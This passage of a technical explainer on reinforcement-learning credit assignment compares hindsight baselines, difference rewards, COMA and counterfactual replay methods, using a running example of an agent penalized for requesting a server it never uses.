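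This works because Megan would have been just as good however Alice played. A baseline that included the final score would also give an advantage of 0, but it would do so in every game, including those that Alice won through her own skill. *Hindsight Value Function for Variance Reduction in Stochastic Dynamic Environment* (2021) points out that a baseline given the entire future equals the return, so the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing. *Value-driven Hindsight Modelling* (2020) avoids the problem by keeping future information out of the baseline. It uses the future only to identify which of its features matter for the return, then trains the agent to predict those features from the present. This can improve the agent's forecasts, but it cannot remove the effect of unforeseeable luck.

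### The two theorems

Let Z stand for anything the trainer knows from later in the episode, and V(s, Z) for the average return of episodes that pass through situation s and share the same Z. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the following advantage gives the correct gradient on average:

advantage = G − [π(a | s) / P(a | s, Z)] × V(s, Z)

Here P(a | s, Z) is the hindsight distribution, and the ratio corrects for any information Z carries about the action. The theorem's one condition is that the ratio must be finite for every action the agent could have taken, which means Z must never rule out any of those actions. The most obvious violation is a Z that records the action itself.

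The second theorem covers the case where Z reveals nothing about the action beyond what the situation already did. Then P(a | s, Z) equals π(a | s), the ratio is 1, and the formula becomes

advantage = G − V(s, Z)

This is still correct on average, and the variance of the advantage is never higher than with the ordinary baseline V(s). With the corrected formula, the variance may be higher, because the ratio can add to it.

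Both of Harutyunyan and colleagues' methods follow from the corrected formula, one with a later situation as Z and the other with the return. This explains why the return-based method needed every action to be compatible with every return. CCA instead looks for a Z that needs no correction.

### A baseline that knows the need

In the running example with p = 0.5, the ordinary baseline of 0.6 gives advantages of 9.4 for a used server, −1.6 for an idle one and −0.6 for no request. Their variance is

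0.1 × 9.4² + 0.4 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 10.04

Suppose the trainer learns after each episode whether the task needed a server, including when the agent didn't have one. The agent could not have known this when it decided whether to request a server, and its decision did not affect the need for one, so the second theorem applies. If the task needed a server, the average return is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it did not, the average is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. The last column shows the change in the request logit x, which is 0.5 times the advantage after a request and −0.5 times the advantage otherwise.

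| Episode | Share | Return | Baseline | Advantage | Change in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, requested | 10% | +10 | 5 | +5 | +2.5 |
| Needed, not requested | 10% | 0 | 5 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Not needed, requested | 40% | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Not needed, not requested | 40% | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |

The average change is 0.2 × 2.5 − 0.8 × 0.25 = +0.30, the correct value. The variance of the advantage is 0.2 × 5² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 5.2, about half of what it was.

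The agent now also learns from the episodes in which it made no request. In those episodes, the ordinary baseline gives an advantage of −0.6 whether or not the task needed a server. The informed baseline gives −5 if the task needed one and +0.5 if it didn't. The trainer needs about 108 episodes with the ordinary baseline, and 54 with the informed one, for the average change in x to be two standard errors above zero.

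The saving in episodes is much larger if an unrelated part of the task earns either 40 or nothing. With the ordinary baseline, the trainer needs about 4,550 episodes, half of them with the server. If the baseline also takes into account whether that part succeeded, the number drops back to 54. This is safe as long as the server doesn't affect that part.

No baseline can cancel the luck completely, because the need raises the value of requesting the server but not the value of doing without it. In the table, x still moves by +2.5 in some episodes and −0.25 in others.

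The guarantee also covers only the advantage, but the update multiplies the advantage by a factor that depends on the action. At p = 0.9, conditioning the baseline on whether the task needs the server cuts the variance of the advantage from 17.6 to 1.9 but raises the variance of the change in x from 0.26 to 1.36. The increase comes from the 2% of episodes in which the task needs the server and the agent has not requested it. In those episodes the baseline is 9, the return is 0, and x changes by −0.9 × (−9) = +8.1. Any function of the situation and a safe Z is a valid baseline, so the trainer can choose a smaller one. With baselines of 1 when the task needs the server and −0.1 when it does not, the variance of the change in x is 0.16.

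### A baseline that knows the use

The log of an episode usually shows whether the agent used the server, but may not show whether the task needed one. An agent that has the server uses it exactly when the task needs it. Use still differs from need, because the agent can only use a server that it requested, so a record of use also shows that the agent made the request.

Every episode with use returns 10, so the baseline for those episodes is 10. The other 90% are episodes with an idle server (40% of all episodes) and episodes without a request (50%). Their average return is 0.4 × (−1) / 0.9 = −0.44.

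| Episode | Share | Return | Baseline | Advantage | Change in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested and used | 10% | +10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Requested and idle | 40% | −1 | −0.44 | −0.56 | −0.28 |
| Not requested | 50% | 0 | −0.44 | +0.44 | −0.22 |

The average change in x is −0.4 × 0.28 − 0.5 × 0.22 = −0.22, but the correct value is +0.30. Training therefore discourages an acquisition that is worth 1.2 on average.

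The baseline has treated the rescued task as pure luck. It expects 10 whenever the agent uses the server, so the request gets no credit for the 10. For any p, the average change is

−0.8 × p(1 − p) / (1 − 0.2p)

This is always negative and does not include the reward for a rescue, so the agent would learn to do without the server even if a rescue were worth 1,000. The result is slightly worse than ignoring the rescues, which would give −0.20 at p = 0.5.

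A trainer could easily miss the mistake because it lowers the variance of the advantage to 0.22, compared with 5.2 for the valid baseline. Anyone who compared baselines by variance, or by how well they predict the return, would choose the wrong one.

### Why the correction does not repair it

The first theorem allows a Z that reveals something about the action, but not one that reveals whether the resource was used. After an episode with use, the probability that the agent made no request is zero, so the ratio for not requesting is 0.5/0 and the condition fails.

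If the trainer applies the formula anyway, the calculation never meets the division by zero, because no episode combines use with no request. The corrected baselines are:

- after use: (0.5 / 1) × 10 = 5, for an advantage of +5
- after a request that stays idle: (0.5 / 0.444) × (−0.444) = −0.5, for an advantage of −0.5
- after no request: (0.5 / 0.556) × (−0.444) = −0.4, for an advantage of +0.4

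The average change in x is 0.1 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.05, a sixth of the correct value. A valid baseline's average effects through the two actions are equal and opposite, so they cancel. Here the baseline of 5 makes requesting less likely, and only episodes in which the agent used a server it never requested could offset this, which is impossible.

The average change has the right sign at p = 0.5, but in general it is p(1 − p) × (1.2 − 2p), which is negative above p = 0.6. Training would therefore settle on requesting the server 60% of the time, although always requesting it is best.

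Mesnard and colleagues also give a version of the corrected formula that updates every action at once, weighting each by its hindsight probability. This version allows a Z that rules actions out, and it gives the correct +0.30 here. But conditioning on whether the resource was used barely reduces the variance of the change in x, which is 2.45, compared with 2.51 for REINFORCE without a baseline and 1.21 for the baseline conditioned on the need.

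### Finding out the need when nothing was acquired

The valid baseline requires knowing whether the task needed a server, even when the agent never had one. If the designers build the training tasks, they can decide this in advance and record it. In other tasks the evidence is less complete, because an agent without a server may hit an error that only a server could resolve, or may take another route and never reach that point. A reviewer or a second language model could read the transcript and judge whether a server would have helped, but may be more likely to decide that one was needed when the agent had a server and used it.

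A record that misses some of these needs is partly a record of use. Suppose the trainer notices every need when the agent has the server but only some of them when it does not:

| Needs noticed when the agent has no server | Average change in x |
|---|---|
| None | −0.22 |
| 28% | about 0 |
| 50% | +0.12 |
| 90% | +0.27 |
| All | +0.30 |

A moderately good record therefore gives the right direction in this example, but it weakens the signal, and more episodes do not correct that.

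A better solution is to admit the uncertainty. Nota, Thomas and Da Silva (2021), in *Posterior Value Functions*, treat such facts as hidden parts of the situation. After the episode, the trainer works out how probable each hidden possibility was, given everything that has since come to light, and averages the corresponding values to obtain the baseline. If the agent had the server, the trainer knows whether the task needed it, and the baseline is 5 or −0.5 as before. If the agent had no server and the episode left no clue, the probability of need stays at 20%, and the baseline is

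0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.6

This baseline depends on what the agent did, since it equals 0.6 only when there was no request. It is valid because its average after a request is also 0.6, so it favours neither action. Mesnard and colleagues prove this in general, provided the model behind the probabilities is exact. The average change in x is 0.1 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.30, and the variance of the advantage is 0.1 × 5² + 0.4 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 2.78, compared with 5.2 for the baseline that always uses the need. An episode without a request returns 0 whatever the need, so using information about the need there only adds variance.

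The drawback is that the trainer has to know what share of tasks need a server, which here is 20%. If the trainer believes that only 5% do, the baseline after no request becomes −0.225 and the average change in x drops to +0.09.

Nota and colleagues prove that these baselines never increase variance compared with ordinary value functions. This result probably applies only to the variance of the advantage, because the baseline in the p = 0.9 example belongs to the same family and makes the update noisier.

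### When the agent causes the need

Whether the baseline can safely use a fact depends on which decision the trainer is judging. Suppose a careless command at step 1 fills the agent's own disk, so that the task now needs a server. Even with the server, the episode ends with a return of 6 instead of 10. The need already exists when the agent requests the server at step 3, so the baseline for that request may take it into account. But the command at step 1 caused the need. If the baseline for that command took the need into account, it would be 6 after the careless command and 10 after a careful one, so both advantages would be zero and the agent would never learn to be careful.

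Requesting a resource can also create a need for it. An agent with a powerful machine may choose a heavier method that only this machine can run. Need would then be more common after a request than without one, so it would give some information about whether the agent made the request, though less than use does. To prevent this, the trainer can define need by the state of the task just before the request, for instance by whether a reference solution from that point requires a server.

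### Learning which information is safe

In all these cases, somebody has to know which facts the action leaves untouched. Researchers have long used such facts where they were obvious. Mesnard and colleagues mention baselines that include the moves other agents make at the same moment, or an opponent's private information in the game StarCraft II. CCA is meant to find safe information without such help. Alongside the agent's policy, it trains three networks:

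1. The hindsight network reads the whole episode and produces a short summary for each step. This summary serves as Z.
2. The value network predicts the return from the situation and the summary. Its errors also train the hindsight network, which encourages summaries that contain whatever made the return high or low.
3. The action predictor tries to guess from the situation and the summary which action the agent took.

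An independence loss then penalises the hindsight network whenever the predictor's output differs from the policy's probabilities. If the agent requests the server half the time, the predictor should still give a 50% chance of a request after seeing the summary. The predictor is trained only to predict accurately, so the hindsight network cannot lower the loss by making the predictor worse. Each step has its own summary, so the summary for the request can include the need for a server while the one for the careless command omits it.

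Mesnard and colleagues note that perfect independence is hard to achieve in practice, so training may allow a small tolerance. They tried two measures of dependence, and the choice between them could matter for idle resources. Mutual information measures how much the summary reduces uncertainty about the action on average. In the running example, knowing whether the agent used the server reduces uncertainty about the request by only 11%, because 90% of episodes show no use, which reveals little about the request. A 10% tolerance, which they used in one experiment, would nearly accept a summary that reverses the gradient. The other measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows without limit as the predictor becomes certain that the agent did not take some action. It would respond strongly to the 10% of episodes with use. It worked slightly better in their experiments.

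### The bandit experiment

The experiment with that tolerance used a bandit problem, in which each episode is a single decision. The agent sees a number between −10 and 10 and has to choose the same number. Its reward is minus the squared difference between the two numbers, plus random noise. Afterwards it receives a list of feedback values that mix the number it saw, its choice and the noise. A good summary would extract the noise from this list and discard the choice.

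As the noise increased, the performance of an ordinary policy gradient dropped sharply, while CCA was largely unaffected. But CCA did worse with very little noise than at higher levels, because its summaries still contained traces of the action. The agent therefore attributed part of the reward to chance when its own action had entirely determined the outcome. Reducing the weight of the independence loss dramatically lowered performance. The paper compares an agent whose baseline absorbs its own actions to one with "learned helplessness", because it concludes that all actions are equally good. The results are averages over six runs.

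Another experiment linked several copies of the problem, so that every agent received the sum of all the agents' rewards and the other agents replaced the noise. CCA learned faster than the ordinary method and reached better results, but never found the best policy.

### Key-to-door and interleaved tasks

The larger tests used the key-to-door task, where an early key opens a door after a long phase of collecting apples. In the high-variance version, each of the ten apples is worth 1 in some episodes and 10 in others, and the door is worth 1. An agent that collects every apple but ignores the key therefore earns 10 or 100, and its ordinary baseline is 55. Mesnard and colleagues compare the advantages of taking the key and opening the door with those of ignoring both:

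| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Key and door, ordinary baseline | 46 | −44 |
| Neither, ordinary baseline | 45 | −45 |
| Key and door, hindsight baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Neither, hindsight baseline | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary baseline, the value of the apples changes the advantage by 90 and the key changes it by 1. The hindsight baseline includes what an apple was worth in that episode, which the key does not influence, so only the key's difference of 1 remains.

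CCA learned this task quickly and consistently. Actor-critic training, a policy gradient with a learned baseline, needed about 3 billion steps before the agent opened the door 80% of the time. Both versions of hindsight credit assignment also did worse than CCA. In the low-variance version of the task, where every apple is worth 1, actor-critic training and CCA both solved the task perfectly, while the two hindsight methods struggled even with the apples. These results are medians over ten runs.

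Opening the door in this task corresponds to using a server, because only an agent with the key can do it. A summary that recorded the door opening would therefore reveal that the agent had the key. In a version of CCA where attention could be inspected, the hindsight network attended mostly to the steps just after the agent picked up an apple and hardly at all to the step where it opened the door. This is encouraging for penalties on idle resources, since nobody had specified that the network should ignore use. But the key is always worth taking in this task, so the experiment shows only that CCA can filter out unrelated rewards. It did not test whether CCA can discover a need that varies between episodes, or learn from a penalty for an unused key.

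In a third test, each episode of 140 steps mixed up to six small tasks in random order. In each task, the agent chose between two coloured boxes and found out in a later room whether it had picked the right one. Two of the tasks were worth 80 and 100, and the other four between 2 and 10. CCA learned all of them in under 500 million steps, while actor-critic training had learned only the two valuable ones after 2 billion. An agent with a small penalty for idle tools and a large reward for its main task is in a similar position. CCA did worse on the low-value tasks when the hindsight network was given only part of the episode, which suggests that the network would need the whole episode to help with a penalty that arrives at the end.

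### Later tests

Newer comparisons are less favourable to CCA, though they use small test problems. Li and colleagues compared it with their own method and others on a 100-step version of their test, which has one branch for skill and one for luck. Without added noise, several earlier methods matched or beat theirs. When random noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, all the earlier methods, including CCA, did worse, and their own method performed best over 50 runs. The test is severe because the noise adds up to a standard deviation of about 29 over an episode, while the better branch is worth only 0.5 more than the other. Even a summary that captured nearly all the noise could leave enough to hide that difference. Unlike CCA, their method also needs a simulator that can restart from earlier situations.

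Li and colleagues also tested a 2023 successor to CCA, quantile credit assignment, which measures luck by rank. If a return is in the top 20% of what the chosen action usually earns, the baseline is the average of what all actions earn at that rank. In the running example, with exact distributions, a return of 10 is in the top fifth for requests and the return without a request is always 0. The baseline is therefore 5 and the advantage is +5, the same as if the trainer had known about the need. In practice, the trainer has to learn the distributions from data. Li and colleagues judge that the exact version always gives some credit to an action that mattered, but that the learned version may not.

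Kim and colleagues ran a modified version of the bandit experiment. CCA again beat REINFORCE as the noise increased, but its results varied widely between the six runs. They suspect that training becomes unstable because it has to balance improving the policy against keeping the summary independent of the action. The modification may also have contributed. In the original problem, the noise was added to the reward, so a perfect summary could remove it completely. In the new version, the noise shifts the agent's choice before the reward is calculated, so it changes how good each choice turns out to be, just as the need for a server changes how good it was to acquire one. A baseline can cancel only the part of the noise's effect that is the same for every action.

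## What would have happened without the acquisition?

A trainer who can run an episode twice can restore the situation just before the request, withhold the server, and repeat the same random events. The difference between the two returns is the server's value in that episode, so the trainer doesn't need a record of whether the task called for a server.

### Difference rewards

This comparison comes from research on teams of agents that share a single reward. In a large team, the total rises and falls mostly because of what the other agents do, so each agent learns little from it about its own actions. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer set out a remedy in 1999, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. They called it the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. Later work, including a 2004 paper by Adrian Agogino and Tumer,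 uses the name difference reward:

D = G(actual) − G(with this agent's action replaced by a default)

Suppose a team earns 100 in one episode and 60 in the next because the other agents did worse, while one agent's action added 3 both times. Judged by the team's return, this agent would seem to have done badly in the second episode. If the default action adds nothing, D is 3 in both episodes.

Wolpert and Tumer wanted a reward with two properties. The first is alignment with the team's reward, which they called being "factored". If an action raises the agent's own reward, it must also raise the team's. D has this property because its second term does not depend on the agent's action, so a better action raises D and G by the same amount. The second is "learnability", which is the reward's sensitivity to the agent's own action relative to everything else. *Collective Intelligence for Control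 of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that subtracting the second term removes some of the noise from the other agents' activity.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the acquisition cannot always remove all outside influences from an agent's reward. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a team's rewards cannot in general be both aligned with the team's goal and perfectly sensitive to each agent's own actions. Other agents can change how much an action is worth, just as whether a server is needed changes what requesting it is worth, and an aligned reward has to reflect that.

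Subtracting the second term also leaves the policy gradient correct on average. For any number c that does not depend on the action:

Σₐ π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) × c = c × Σₐ ∇π(a | s)

= c × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero. The replay's return is therefore a valid baseline, and the trainer measures it directly instead of training a network to predict it.

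### Removing one acquisition

For a single agent, the trainer can treat each acquisition like a member of the team, with "not acquired" as the default. Suppose again that an unrelated part of the task earns 40 or nothing. If the random events are the same in both runs, that part earns the same amount in both and drops out:

- if the agent used the server: D = (10 + rest) − rest = 10
- if the server stayed idle: D = (−1 + rest) − rest = −1

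The standard deviation falls from 20.5 to 4.4, so the trainer needs about 54 acquiring episodes instead of 1,165, although each of the 54 also needs a replay.

Those savings depend on how faithfully the replay reproduces the unrelated part. If that part comes out differently in the replay, its 40 enters D as noise from two runs instead of one.

| Replays in which the unrelated part ends as before | Standard deviation of D | Acquisitions needed |
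|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 | 54 |
| 95% | 10.0 | 276 |
| 75% | 20.5 | 1,165 |
| 50% (all luck redrawn) | 28.6 | 2,280 |

At 75% agreement, the replay is no better than using the average return without the server, and below that it is worse. In a simulator, the trainer can usually hold outside luck constant, such as when a connection drops or which test file comes up, but the agent's own randomness is harder to control. A language model picks its words partly at random, and reusing the same random numbers helps only until the two transcripts differ, which happens as soon as one mentions a server. If the 40 depends on whether the agent happens to think of the right repair, the replay largely leaves that to chance again.

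### Later actions and later requests

A simpler procedure is to keep all the agent's later actions as logged and delete only the server. An idle server requires no replay, because nothing in the episode used it. Deleting it removes only the penalty, so D is −1. The agent's random choices are the same with and without the server, so they cancel. This assumes only that holding the server did not influence those choices. An agent with a spare server might, for example, be less careful about filling its own disk.

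The procedure fails for a server that the agent used. Without the server, the recorded login returns an error and every command that relied on it fails, whereas a real agent would have tried something else. Suppose a slower route, worth 7, was available. The server then added only 3 in the episodes that needed it, so the average value of requesting it is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. With the later actions held fixed, the trainer would credit the server with the full 10 and estimate +1.2, and the agent would learn to keep requesting a server it should do without. The trainer therefore has to let the policy choose new actions after removing a used server.

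The trainer can combine the two procedures by editing the log when a server sat idle and replaying the episode only when the agent used the server. About 11 of the 54 acquisitions would need a replay.

If the replay lets the policy choose again, the agent may request the server a few steps later. Suppose it can wait until the need appears and still get a server in time. Waiting then earns 10 in 20% of episodes and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.0, compared with 1.2 for an early request. If the replay withholds the server only at step 3, the early request gains nothing over waiting when the task needs a server and loses 1 when it doesn't. D then averages −0.8, which is correct because 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8.

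If the replay blocks the server for the whole episode, D for the early request averages +1.2. This baseline is still valid as long as the trainer also computes D for the episodes in which the agent waited, where D averages +2.0. A trainer who replays only the early requests and scores every other episode as zero would teach the agent to request too soon.

### Which default to use

"Not acquired" is the obvious default, but the proof allows any other that does not depend on the agent's choice. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* notes that the advantages of difference rewards also hold for other fixed values, or for an average over the possible actions. The choice does affect the variance. The table gives the number of real episodes the trainer needs in the running example, assuming exact replays with the same luck:

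| How often the agent requests the server | Default: no server | Default: server |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,150 | 57 |
| 50% | 112 | 112 |
| 90% | 60 | 574 |

When the agent's action matches the default, D is zero and the episode contributes nothing. The number of replays is between 54 and 58 in every row and column, so the default only determines how many uninformative episodes accompany the replays. An agent that has almost stopped requesting the server learns fastest if the trainer replays its episodes with the server added. This could help with the early-training trap, since the agent would no longer have to make requests to learn their value. The replays wouldn't help if the agent still doesn't know how to use the server.

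The proof requires a default that does not depend on the action, so the default cannot be "whatever the agent did not do". Using that default in this example would make the average change in x 0.6 instead of 0.3, giving the request twice its proper weight relative to other decisions.

The trainer could also use replays to redefine the penalty, applying λ whenever the task reward is no higher with the server than without it. An agent could then no longer avoid the penalty with a pointless login, because removing the server would leave the task reward the same. However, the penalty would depend on need rather than use, so an agent could be penalized for a server that did real work but didn't raise the task reward. It would also be penalized for both of two interchangeable servers, since removing either one alone wouldn't change the reward.

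### COMA

Early difference rewards relied on a simulator, or on a formula for the team's reward. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the simulator with a learned estimate. Their method, COMA, trains a critic, a network that estimates the expected return Q of any combination of the agents' actions. For each agent, it subtracts the average over the actions that agent might have taken, with the others' actions held fixed:

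advantage = Q(s, all actions) − Σᵤ π(u) × Q(s, others' actions, u)

Wolpert and Tumer had already described a reward of this form, the "aristocrat utility", which compares an agent's action with its average action. With this reward, the designer doesn't have to choose a default action, a choice that Foerster and colleagues say is hard in many applications.

"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tests COMA on StarCraft battles in which a separate agent with a limited field of view controls each unit. The table gives the average percentage of battles won over 35 training runs. The middle column shows results for the same method with an ordinary baseline, so the difference between it and COMA measures the effect of the counterfactual baseline.

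| Team | COMA | Ordinary baseline | Independent learners (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87% | 83% | 56% |
| 5 marines | 81% | 71% | 63% |
| 5 wraiths | 82% | 76% | 57% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47% | 39% | 27% |

With only one agent, COMA's baseline is the ordinary V(s), because there are no other agents' actions to hold fixed. With an exact critic and p = 0.5, the advantage is +0.6 for requesting a server and −0.6 for not requesting one, with no noise. But the critic has to learn these values from the same noisy returns, and its errors bias the advantage estimates. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as computing the difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. Such a critic predicts averages, so it does not show what would have happened in a particular episode.

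*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) bases COMA's critic on the agents' histories, pointing out that the original paper was incorrect to use the current state alone. A critic for an idle penalty would likewise need to know what the agent had acquired earlier, unless the current state lists it.

### Dr.Reinforce

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that Q is needlessly hard to learn because its targets shift as the policies change. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, computes the difference in reward at each step and sums these differences over the rest of the episode. If the reward formula is unknown, they train a network to predict the reward of a single step, which is an ordinary regression problem.

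The experiments compared the methods over ten runs each on two grid games with teams of various sizes. In the first game, rovers had to spread out over landmarks. Dr.Reinforce with the exact reward formula always learned good policies. The version with a learned reward matched it with three rovers and fell behind with larger teams, though it still beat COMA. In the second game, predators had to keep a moving prey in sight, and the learned version stayed close to the exact one. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than independent learners.

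Dr.Reinforce would not work for a late penalty. At each step, it takes the reward the agent received and subtracts the average reward of the actions the policy might have taken there. The actual action comes from the same policy, so at every later step this difference averages to zero whatever the agent did earlier. On average, an action is therefore credited only with the reward at its own step. Suppose the agent reaches the last step with an idle server. It receives a penalty of −1 whatever it does there, so the difference is −1 − (−1) = 0 and the earlier request for the server is never penalized.

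Castellini and colleagues prove that their baseline leaves the gradient unbiased, but the proof assumes that the subtracted rewards don't depend on the agent's action. They can, because the action can change later situations and the rewards depend on those. This probably did little harm in the grid games, where a good move is rewarded almost at once. An acquisition may affect rewards much later, so the trainer has to compare whole returns with and without it.

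In newer work on teams, *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) keeps each agent's rewards separate and traces which agents can influence which others, and how soon. An agent's action receives credit for another agent's reward only from the first step at which it could have had any effect. For ten agents that never affect one another, the paper's upper bound on the data required is one tenth of the bound for ordinary training. When assigning credit for a server request, a trainer could similarly ignore every reward that arrives before the server has started up. This would not exclude the unrelated reward of 40 if it arrives later.

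### Learning to replay

Foerster and colleagues observe that StarCraft cannot be replayed exactly, and the same is true of most real settings. Kim and colleagues therefore train a model to produce the replay. An ordinary world model predicts the next situation from the current one and the agent's action. To simulate an episode without the server, it has to generate everything else that might happen, including every dropped connection and user message. A counterfactual world model also receives the recorded step, so it only has to predict what would have been different. Kim and colleagues compare the ordinary model to one that generates content and the counterfactual model to one that edits it.

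They describe each step as

next situation = f(situation, action, u)

where u stands for all the luck at that step. The recorded step reveals something about u, and the model reuses it with a different action. The trainer can teach it with pairs of simulated steps that share the same luck but have different actions. Without a simulator, the trainer can use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture of the next situation. Running it backwards recovers noise that would have produced the recorded picture, and running it forwards again with another action gives the alternative.

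Their training method, REINFORCE Look Back, works as follows:

1. The agent completes a real episode.
2. The model generates several alternative versions from the point of a decision. In each, the agent draws a new action from its policy and carries on, while the luck stays as recorded.
3. The baseline for each version is the average return of the others, and all versions contribute to the update.

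The comparison method, called RLOO, is the same except that every version has its own luck.

The updates are unbiased if the counterfactuals are exact, the agent's choices in the alternatives are freshly sampled, and the luck at each step is independent of the luck at other steps and unaffected by the policy. Several accounts of how luck works can give the same probabilities but disagree about what would have happened in a particular episode. The model doesn't need to find the true one, because they all give the right gradient on average and differ only in variance. On RiverSwim, a small test problem, the researchers tried twelve ways of sharing luck. All gave the right gradient, with variance ranging from about the same as RLOO's to about half of it, depending mostly on the stage of training.

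In the server example, the independence condition holds if an outside event creates the need in the middle of the episode. If the need is instead a hidden feature of the task from the start, it persists from step to step, and Kim and colleagues leave such cases for future work. A trainer who builds the tasks can avoid this problem by including the need in the situation that the model receives, while still hiding it from the agent.

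The log may also not record the luck that matters. Kim and colleagues give the example of a gamble that nobody played. Similarly, if the agent had no server, the log may not show whether one would have helped. The model then has to sample whether a server was needed, conditional on the rest of the episode, and the baseline approximates the posterior value function of Nota and colleagues.

### When sharing luck helps

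Sharing luck reduces variance only if most of the luck affects all actions alike. Kim and colleagues split the luck into two parts. σ_luck is the scatter in the return that remains after averaging over the agent's actions. σ_inter is the scatter in how much better or worse a particular action does than that average. With m versions per episode, Look Back is certain to have no more variance than RLOO if

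σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) × σ_inter

For m = 4, σ_luck has to be about 3.8 times σ_inter. In the running example with p = 0.5, suppose the need arises after the request. If nothing else affects the return, both figures are 2.2 and the condition fails. With the unrelated 40 or nothing, σ_luck rises to 20.1 and the condition holds easily. The variance of the change in x, per group of four versions, is:

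| | Shared luck (Look Back) | Independent luck (RLOO) |
|---|---|---|
| Server only | 1.43 | 0.82 |
| Server and unrelated 40 or nothing | 1.43 | 34.2 |

In the first row, sharing luck makes the estimate worse because all four versions face the same need. They sample a server's value in only one task, whereas four independent versions would sample it in four. In the second row, the shared 40 cancels and the variance is 24 times lower. Look Back would need about 63 real episodes in either case.

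Kim and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small problem where luck decides which of two actions is better. With no other luck involved, Look Back had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO. When they added luck that affected both actions equally and had three times the spread, the ratio fell to 0.35. For the same reason, more versions per episode are not always better. In their bandit problem, variance was lowest with groups of four to eight.

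### When the model is wrong

If the model makes mistakes, the bias is at most z × η, where η is the average error in the predicted return of an alternative version and z is the largest possible size of ∇ log π. In the server example at p = 0.5, z is 0.5 and the correct average change in x is 0.3, so x is guaranteed to move in the right direction on average only if η is below 0.6. That is hard to achieve if the episode also contains a reward of 40, though errors that affect all versions equally cancel.

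Information about the original action may also leak into the alternatives, which would make the baseline depend on that action. The researchers tested their diffusion model for this. A classifier could predict the original action from the recovered noise with 98% accuracy, although exact noise would contain no information about it. When the classifier used the finished alternatives instead, its accuracy was 53.4%, no better than the 54.8% it achieved from the scene and the new action alone, so the leak apparently did not reach the alternatives.

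Exact replays do not have this problem, and a separate test suggests how accurate estimates with a learned model can be. In the bandit problem, with noise of standard deviation 30, the bias of Look Back with a learned model was 0.1% of the size of the gradient, while the bias of CCA was 2.2 times that size. The variance was 1,551 for Look Back and 18,794 for RLOO. After ten million interactions with exact replays, the average reward was −15.0 for Look Back and −38.9 for RLOO (the best possible average is zero).

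The researchers also compared Look Back with the older methods on the linked, multi-agent version of this problem. They counted every replay as an interaction, so one update with K agents required 1 + K interactions for difference rewards, 1 + 3K for Look Back and 1 + 20K for COMA, which evaluated every alternative action. After ten million interactions, Look Back beat COMA at every team size. It beat difference rewards with 8 and 20 agents and did about as well with 60.

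### The Dinosaur game

The largest test used the dinosaur game that Google's Chrome browser offers when it is offline. The dinosaur has to jump over, duck under or ignore a random series of obstacles. Its actions do not affect the series, so replays can share it. The diffusion model learned from 150,000 recorded decisions. The table gives the share of obstacles the dinosaur hit after training, averaged over 15 runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

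| | Exact replays | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Look Back (shared luck) | 3.29% ± 0.36 | 3.77% ± 1.15 |
| RLOO (independent luck) | 7.31% ± 14.21 | 7.89% ± 14.10 |

The large spread in the second row suggests that very few runs may account for the difference in averages. A single failed run that hit almost 60% of obstacles would be enough to produce both the 7.31% average and the 14.21 spread. The other 14 runs would then have averaged about 3.6%, close to Look Back. On this evidence, shared luck made training more reliable but may have improved a typical run very little. PPO, which uses no replays, reached 3.27% ± 0.86.

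On the key-to-door task, agents trained by Look Back with a learned model succeeded in 98.2% of episodes after about two million steps, and agents trained by PPO succeeded in 98.1%. Look Back had a clearer advantage on a task with several delayed and interleaved choices, where it reached 99.99% and RLOO with real episodes reached 82.0%. These are averages over five runs. None of these experiments penalized an agent for acquiring a resource it never used.

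### When replay is impossible or too expensive

A trainer can restore a file system or a virtual machine to an earlier state, but cannot do the same for a person the agent has emailed, a supplier it has paid or a colleague it has asked for a permission. The colleague may answer a second request differently because of the first. Replays are therefore safest in a closed test environment where the trainer simulates the other parties, although they are then only as realistic as the simulation.

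Replays also take time. If the agent requests a server at step 3 of a 200-step episode, one replay is nearly as long as the episode. With ten acquisition decisions spread evenly over the episode, replaying each once takes about 1,000 steps, five times the original. Kim and colleagues suggest generating alternatives only from the first step and reusing them for all later decisions. The updates stay unbiased, but their variance rises because the alternatives are in different situations by then.

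Using a learned model avoids outside effects but is not necessarily faster. In the Dinosaur game, 100 updates took 75 minutes with the learned model and about 7 minutes with the simulator. A learned model is useful mainly where real interaction is slow, risky or impossible to repeat.

The model also needs examples of tasks done both with and without the resource. The guarantee that its errors shrink with more data assumes that the training data cover the situations in the alternatives. If an agent always requests a server, there are no records of how tasks go without one, so the model would have to guess. In the bandit experiments, Kim and colleagues collected data from a policy that acted at random half the time. A trainer could also get examples of both choices by refusing some requests at random.

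Even without a model, random refusals allow a direct comparison between episodes with and without the server. But luck differs between the two groups, so the unrelated noise no longer cancels. Each refusal also loses 1.2 on average, because the request was worth making in this example.

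## How should one penalty be divided among several decisions?

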